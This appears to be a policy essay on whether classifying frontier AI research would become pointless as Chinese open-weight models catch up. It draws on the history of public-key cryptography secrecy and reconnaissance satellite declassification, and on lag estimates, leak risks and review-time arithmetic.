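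GCHQ made little use of the idea. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principle, along with a way for two strangers to agree on a key in public, which Malcolm Williamson had already found at GCHQ. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced RSA, the method Cocks had found about four years earlier. GCHQ kept its earlier discovery secret for another twenty years. Ellis wrote a history of the work in 1987, but the agency did not release it until December 1997, a few weeks after he died.

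GCHQ could keep its own employees' work secret under ordinary secrecy rules. The NSA had a harder time keeping the Americans' work secret, because they worked at universities and wanted to publish. In July 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own initiative, wrote to a professional society of engineers to warn that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might break arms export laws. Hellman took legal advice and presented his students' papers himself so that they would not bear the risk.

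In 1978 the government imposed invention secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within months.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a legal power to review cryptography research before publication, comparable to the government's power over nuclear information, but he didn't get it. In 1981, a group of academics and officials instead recommended a voluntary system in which researchers could send their papers to the NSA and the agency could ask them to change or withhold them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Authors were still free to ignore the agency, and open research on cryptography kept growing.

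The NSA was in a weaker position in the 1970s than it is now with AI companies. Academics' careers depend on publishing, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI already keep many of their methods from competitors and have other business with the government to protect. Three large companies are also easier to persuade to stay silent than a whole academic field. The NSA learned of the 2026 weaknesses from the companies before anyone published them, while in the 1970s it often reacted to work that other researchers had already seen.

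A 1989 case is more like the present one because it involved a company. Ralph Merkle, another pioneer of public-key cryptography, wrote a paper on new ciphers for his employer, Xerox, which sent it to the NSA for review. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. Someone then passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, who posted it online.

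## Would private AI progress make classification pointless?

Within months, private AI progress would probably make it pointless to keep some AI research classified, but not all of it. Chinese companies would likely match a secret method for cutting training costs long before officials released it. A secret way of breaking encryption could be worth hiding even after a few rivals had found it. The satellite case also differs because the companies that matched the NRO's old cameras weren't bound by its secrecy rules, whereas secrecy over AI would bind the leading companies themselves.

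Applied to AI, the popular account of the satellites has four premises:

1. Outsiders soon reach the secret capability.
2. Once they have reached it, secrecy protects nothing.
3. Officials notice.
4. Officials release the secret.

If outsiders have the capability and hiding it protects nothing, classification is pointless. It can still last a long time if officials don't notice or don't act. The NRO's name stayed classified for almost 19 years after the *Washington Post* made it widely known.

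### How far behind the outsiders are

If the government classified the work of American AI companies, the most important outsiders would be Chinese. Chinese companies also make the best open-weight models, so their progress determines how good a model everyone else can get.

To estimate how far behind these models are, researchers give many models the same tests and look for the date when a closed American model first did as well as the newest open one. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of its estimates, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI (2026)) and later the strongest open-weight model of June 2026, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking skills, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models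 on Cyber?*

| Published | Models and skill | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
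| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind in DeepSeek's own results and eight months behind in CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so no developer could have prepared for those. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, also found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimates are therefore probably more accurate. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, with Chinese developers under pressure from export controls.

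There is no clear trend in how far open models lag. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, and its 2026 figure was smaller, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap widened.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the followers will take to reach today's best model. An official deciding whether to classify something needs to know the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure in advance.

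That gap may be longer for the most dangerous skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, by the British and American institutes in July 2026. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 wasn't harmless, since it finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of its ten attempts.

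The estimates also start from the day a company released a model, although the company may have had it for some time. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. The company kept o1, its first "reasoning" model, secret for ten months. If outsiders match a model kept secret that long six months after its release, its maker has had the capability to itself for 16 months.

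Redwood Research adds that companies now tend to release models soon after training them. But Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the encryption weaknesses in 2026, and a government that classified AI work would presumably withhold more models.

### Rediscovery and leaks

Test scores don't show whether a model's makers know a particular secret. The evidence about methods is more anecdotal, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. After OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems at length before answering, several other developers made similar models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, seven months after its release.

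In both examples, the imitators started after someone had shown it was possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since a developer who knows a breakthrough is possible will put more effort into it. While OpenAI kept o1 secret, nobody else released a reasoning model.

The encryption weaknesses are better evidence that others can discover a secret without any such hint, because Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately. They may not have found the same ones, though. Without AI, American academics rediscovered GCHQ's secret public-key method about four years after GCHQ found it.

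Secrets also leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways an outsider could obtain a company's methods. A company can keep a model's weights, which are a large file, on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can give a good one away in conversation. Experts consulted for the study rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

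Whether secrecy could hold depends on which of these problems is worse. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters, according to Geo News, that the NSA's proposed rules for codebreaking research would fail because foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Better security would not prevent this kind of rediscovery.

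Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more worried about leaks. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a spy could pick up the companies' secrets at any San Francisco party. He thought strict security could still protect those secrets, and that within a few years having them would matter more than having a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger.

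Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think the problem is manageable. Companies could adopt the lower levels of protection without much disruption, but the two highest would involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need the government's help to reach those two levels.

Aschenbrenner may have overrated the methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that companies have valuable private techniques, but that these help more in making small, efficient models than the most capable ones. Epoch AI likewise thinks computing power matters most, and that a developer with a tenth as much probably can't make up the difference by copying. On this view, a leaked method would not let China catch up with the United States. It could help a group with little money more, because such a group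 needs a small model that is cheap to run.

### What classification would change

Chinese developers have kept within months of American ones partly by learning from them, and classification would make that harder. One way to learn is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude. About four billion can be enough to transfer much of a strong model's ability. If the government kept the best American models secret, Chinese developers couldn't distil them and would probably fall further behind.

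The analogy with satellites is weakest here. Most of the commercial satellites that matched the NRO's cameras were American and flew under American licences. Classifying the work of today's leading AI companies would be like classifying the commercial satellite Ikonos before its launch. The government could do much of this through contracts, clearances and informal requests, even without a new law.

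The American government would still be unable to control foreign developers, just as it could not control the sellers of French and Russian satellite pictures. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier but dozens in China with competitive models. They include the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Gul concludes that China has no single point of failure. His evidence comes partly from a marketplace where developers choose between models, and a cheap model can do well there without being the most capable. But the chance that someone rediscovers a secret depends on the number of competent groups as well as the strength of the best one, since only one group has to find it.

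Classification could also slow the Americans down. One of Reuters' sources said the pause in codebreaking research had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The 90-day figure probably doesn't apply to codebreaking, because it refers to models in general and is at the low end of the estimates. If it did apply, and the Chinese had kept working, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. A longer pause would be a bad way to protect a lead of less than a year.

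Epoch AI says the pattern could break because companies with the best models can use them to speed up their own research. If the speedup becomes large, the leaders could pull further ahead even without secrecy, and the lag of recent years would be a poor guide to the future.

### Old photographs and old methods

By 1995, a CORONA photograph of a Soviet airfield taken in 1966 could not help anyone attack it, because it showed where things used to be. People who had already seen such photographs lost nothing when others saw them. A method is different because people can use it again. A way of breaking into a computer, however old, works until someone fixes the flaw.

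So whether secrecy still protects anything once outsiders have the capability depends on which outsiders have it and what the secrecy is for. A secret kept to stay ahead of China is no longer useful once China has it, but one kept to deny terrorists a weapon is useful as long as they don't have it. The United States still classifies the design of hydrogen bombs, although several other countries have built them, because every further owner would add to the danger.

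A Chinese company that matched a secret American capability and kept it to itself would therefore do much less to make the secrecy pointless than one that released the capability in an open-weight model. After such a release, secrecy would protect very little because, as AISI points out, nobody can recall an open-weight model and users can remove its safeguards.

Even then, other secrets can become more valuable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported on an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive them. An attacker can read a fix to find the flaw. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Progress in AI is therefore a reason to keep such fixes secret for a few days, which mattered less when an expert needed weeks to write an attack.

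Codebreaking methods could stay dangerous for much longer. Castro mentions the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information. An adversary who stores messages today can read them once a method becomes available, even if everyone has since moved to better encryption. The method therefore stays useful for as long as the old messages are worth reading.

Other AI secrets become outdated at least as fast as satellite cameras. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could get the same result after four years with one sixty-fourth of the computing power. Keeping a four-year-old method for cheaper training secret would therefore protect little.

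| Secret | Does it lose its value with age? | Does it matter if more people have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Old reconnaissance photograph | Usually | Hardly |
| Method for training models cheaply | Yes, within a few years | Mostly to competitors, and to groups with little computing power |
| Method for attacking a software flaw | Only when users have installed the fix | Yes, until then |
| Method for breaking encryption | Only when the encrypted messages no longer matter | Yes |
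| Method for making a weapon | Perhaps never | Yes |

### Whether officials would notice

With satellites, officials could compare a company's advertised resolution with their own, though Stapleton Roy got the comparison wrong in 2000 by mixing up two units. With AI, the government's CAISI can download an open-weight model and test it. An official who relied on DeepSeek's own scores would have thought the American lead was six months shorter than CAISI's tests indicated.

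Tests of general ability won't show whether a rival knows one particular method. A Chinese laboratory that broke a widely used form of encryption would have good reason to keep it secret, and so would its government. American officials could keep guarding the same method for years from people who already had it. If they learned this through spying, they might have to keep that knowledge secret too, and then could not cite it publicly as a reason to release the method.

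Officials are much more likely to notice when a rival publishes or sells something, so open-weight models are the closest thing in AI to satellite images that are sold openly.

### How long a useless secret could last

The satellite record gives little reason to expect prompt release. After the first proposal to declassify each program, the government took eight years to declassify POPPY and more than 14 to declassify GAMBIT and HEXAGON.

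As an illustration, suppose that outsiders match an AI secret six months after the government classifies it. Suppose also that secrecy is worthless from then on, and that a review starts the same day and takes as long as those did. The useless share of the secret's life is the length of the review divided by the whole period:

- POPPY's pace: 8 ÷ (0.5 + 8) ≈ 94%
- GAMBIT and HEXAGON's pace: 14 ÷ (0.5 + 14) ≈ 97%

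The next table varies both figures. It includes a seven-month review, about as long as GRAB's took.

| Outsiders match the secret after | Review takes 7 months | 2 years | 8 years | 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64% | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| 6 months | 54% | 80% | 94% | 97% |
| 2 years | 23% | 50% | 80% | 88% |
| 10 years | 6% | 17% | 44% | 58% |

If private developers lag the government by a few months, a secret would be useless for more than half the time it stayed classified, even with the fastest review in the table. Doubling the lag to a year would barely help if the review took a decade. The government would gain more from faster reviews than from a somewhat longer lead, and it controls the speed of its reviews but has little control over its lead.

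But a secret can be useless for 97% of its life and still have been worth keeping, because the first six months may be when it matters. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. If six months of secrecy let banks and hospitals repair their systems, the 14 years of useless secrecy afterwards would be a small drawback by comparison. Those years would still do some harm. For example, researchers couldn't discuss work that is public in China, and users would never learn that they were exposed.

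The illustration also assumes that officials wait for a review, but they could decide when to declassify information at the time they classify it. The 2009 executive order on classification already requires them to try to set a date or event for declassification, and to use ten years if they can't settle on anything earlier. For AI, the event could be the release of an open-weight model with the same capability. Someone would still have to check that this had happened, and agencies could seek exemptions.

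Companies might speed up declassification. POPPY had no customers waiting for it, but a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model wants to sell it and would press officials for permission. It would have much less interest in publishing how the model works. In a 2025 press report reposted on Slashdot, a Google DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the government declassified a company's method, the company would probably keep it as a trade secret, so the public still wouldn't learn it.

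### The four layers of secrecy in AI

The four layers of satellite secrecy (the activity, the operator, the programme data and the images) each have an equivalent in AI, but the AI layers would probably become public in a different order.

The existence of a secret AI programme would become public first. A large one needs data centres, which commercial satellites can photograph, and hundreds of researchers, whose former colleagues would wonder where they had gone. The NSA's requests to the AI companies reached the newspapers within about two months of the first reported pause.

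Admitting that an AI programme exists could give away more than admitting to the satellites did. The Soviet Union learned almost nothing technical from Carter's speech in 1978. But if officials said that AI had found a weakness in a particular kind of encryption, every rival would know where to look, and the history of o1 suggests that knowing where to look can be a large part of the work. Officials would have good reason to admit to a programme in general terms and refuse to confirm any specific result.

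The operator's identity would become public at about the same time. Only a few American companies could run such a programme, and they answer to investors, customers and employees. An office inside an intelligence agency could stay hidden for longer, as the NRO did, but few people outside government would benefit from learning its name.

The models, or at least access to them, would come next. A company can sell a model's answers and keep its weights, roughly as satellite companies sell pictures without selling the camera. Officials could allow this in stages, starting with selected customers. The weights could stay secret for much longer, because they are easier to guard than methods and impossible to take back once released. The weights most likely to be released early would be those of an old model that open-weight models had already surpassed.

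Officials would release methods last, but outsiders might learn them sooner than some of the other things kept secret. CORONA's pictures and technical details came out within months of each other because both were obsolete. But an old AI model's methods may still be used in the newest one, so companies and officials would both want to protect them. Meanwhile, researchers would change jobs, and rivals would work out the same ideas themselves. Methods are therefore the most likely of the four to end up officially secret but widely known.

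### When the satellite pattern would repeat

For private progress to make an AI secret pointless, and for officials then to give it up, several conditions would have to hold:

- Somebody beyond the reach of American secrecy would have to match the capability and publish or sell it. China's open-weight developers do this now, but they could stop. Epoch AI noted signs in 2026 that Alibaba was releasing fewer of its models openly, and the Chinese government could classify AI research too.
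- One more holder would have to add little danger, either because the capability was never very dangerous or because defenders had dealt with it.
- Officials would have to be able to confirm the match without exposing what they were hiding.
- Someone with influence would have to want the secret out. Martin Faga and Al Gore played this part for the satellites, and for AI it would most likely be a company with something to sell.

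A classified method for training models cheaply could meet all of these conditions within two or three years, if the company that invented it no longer cared about keeping it secret. A codebreaking method would remain too dangerous to declassify until organisations had replaced the encryption it broke and the messages already collected were no longer sensitive, which could take decades for diplomatic or medical records. A method for making a biological weapon might never qualify, even if a model that could supply it were free to download, because officials could still hope that most users would not know what to ask.
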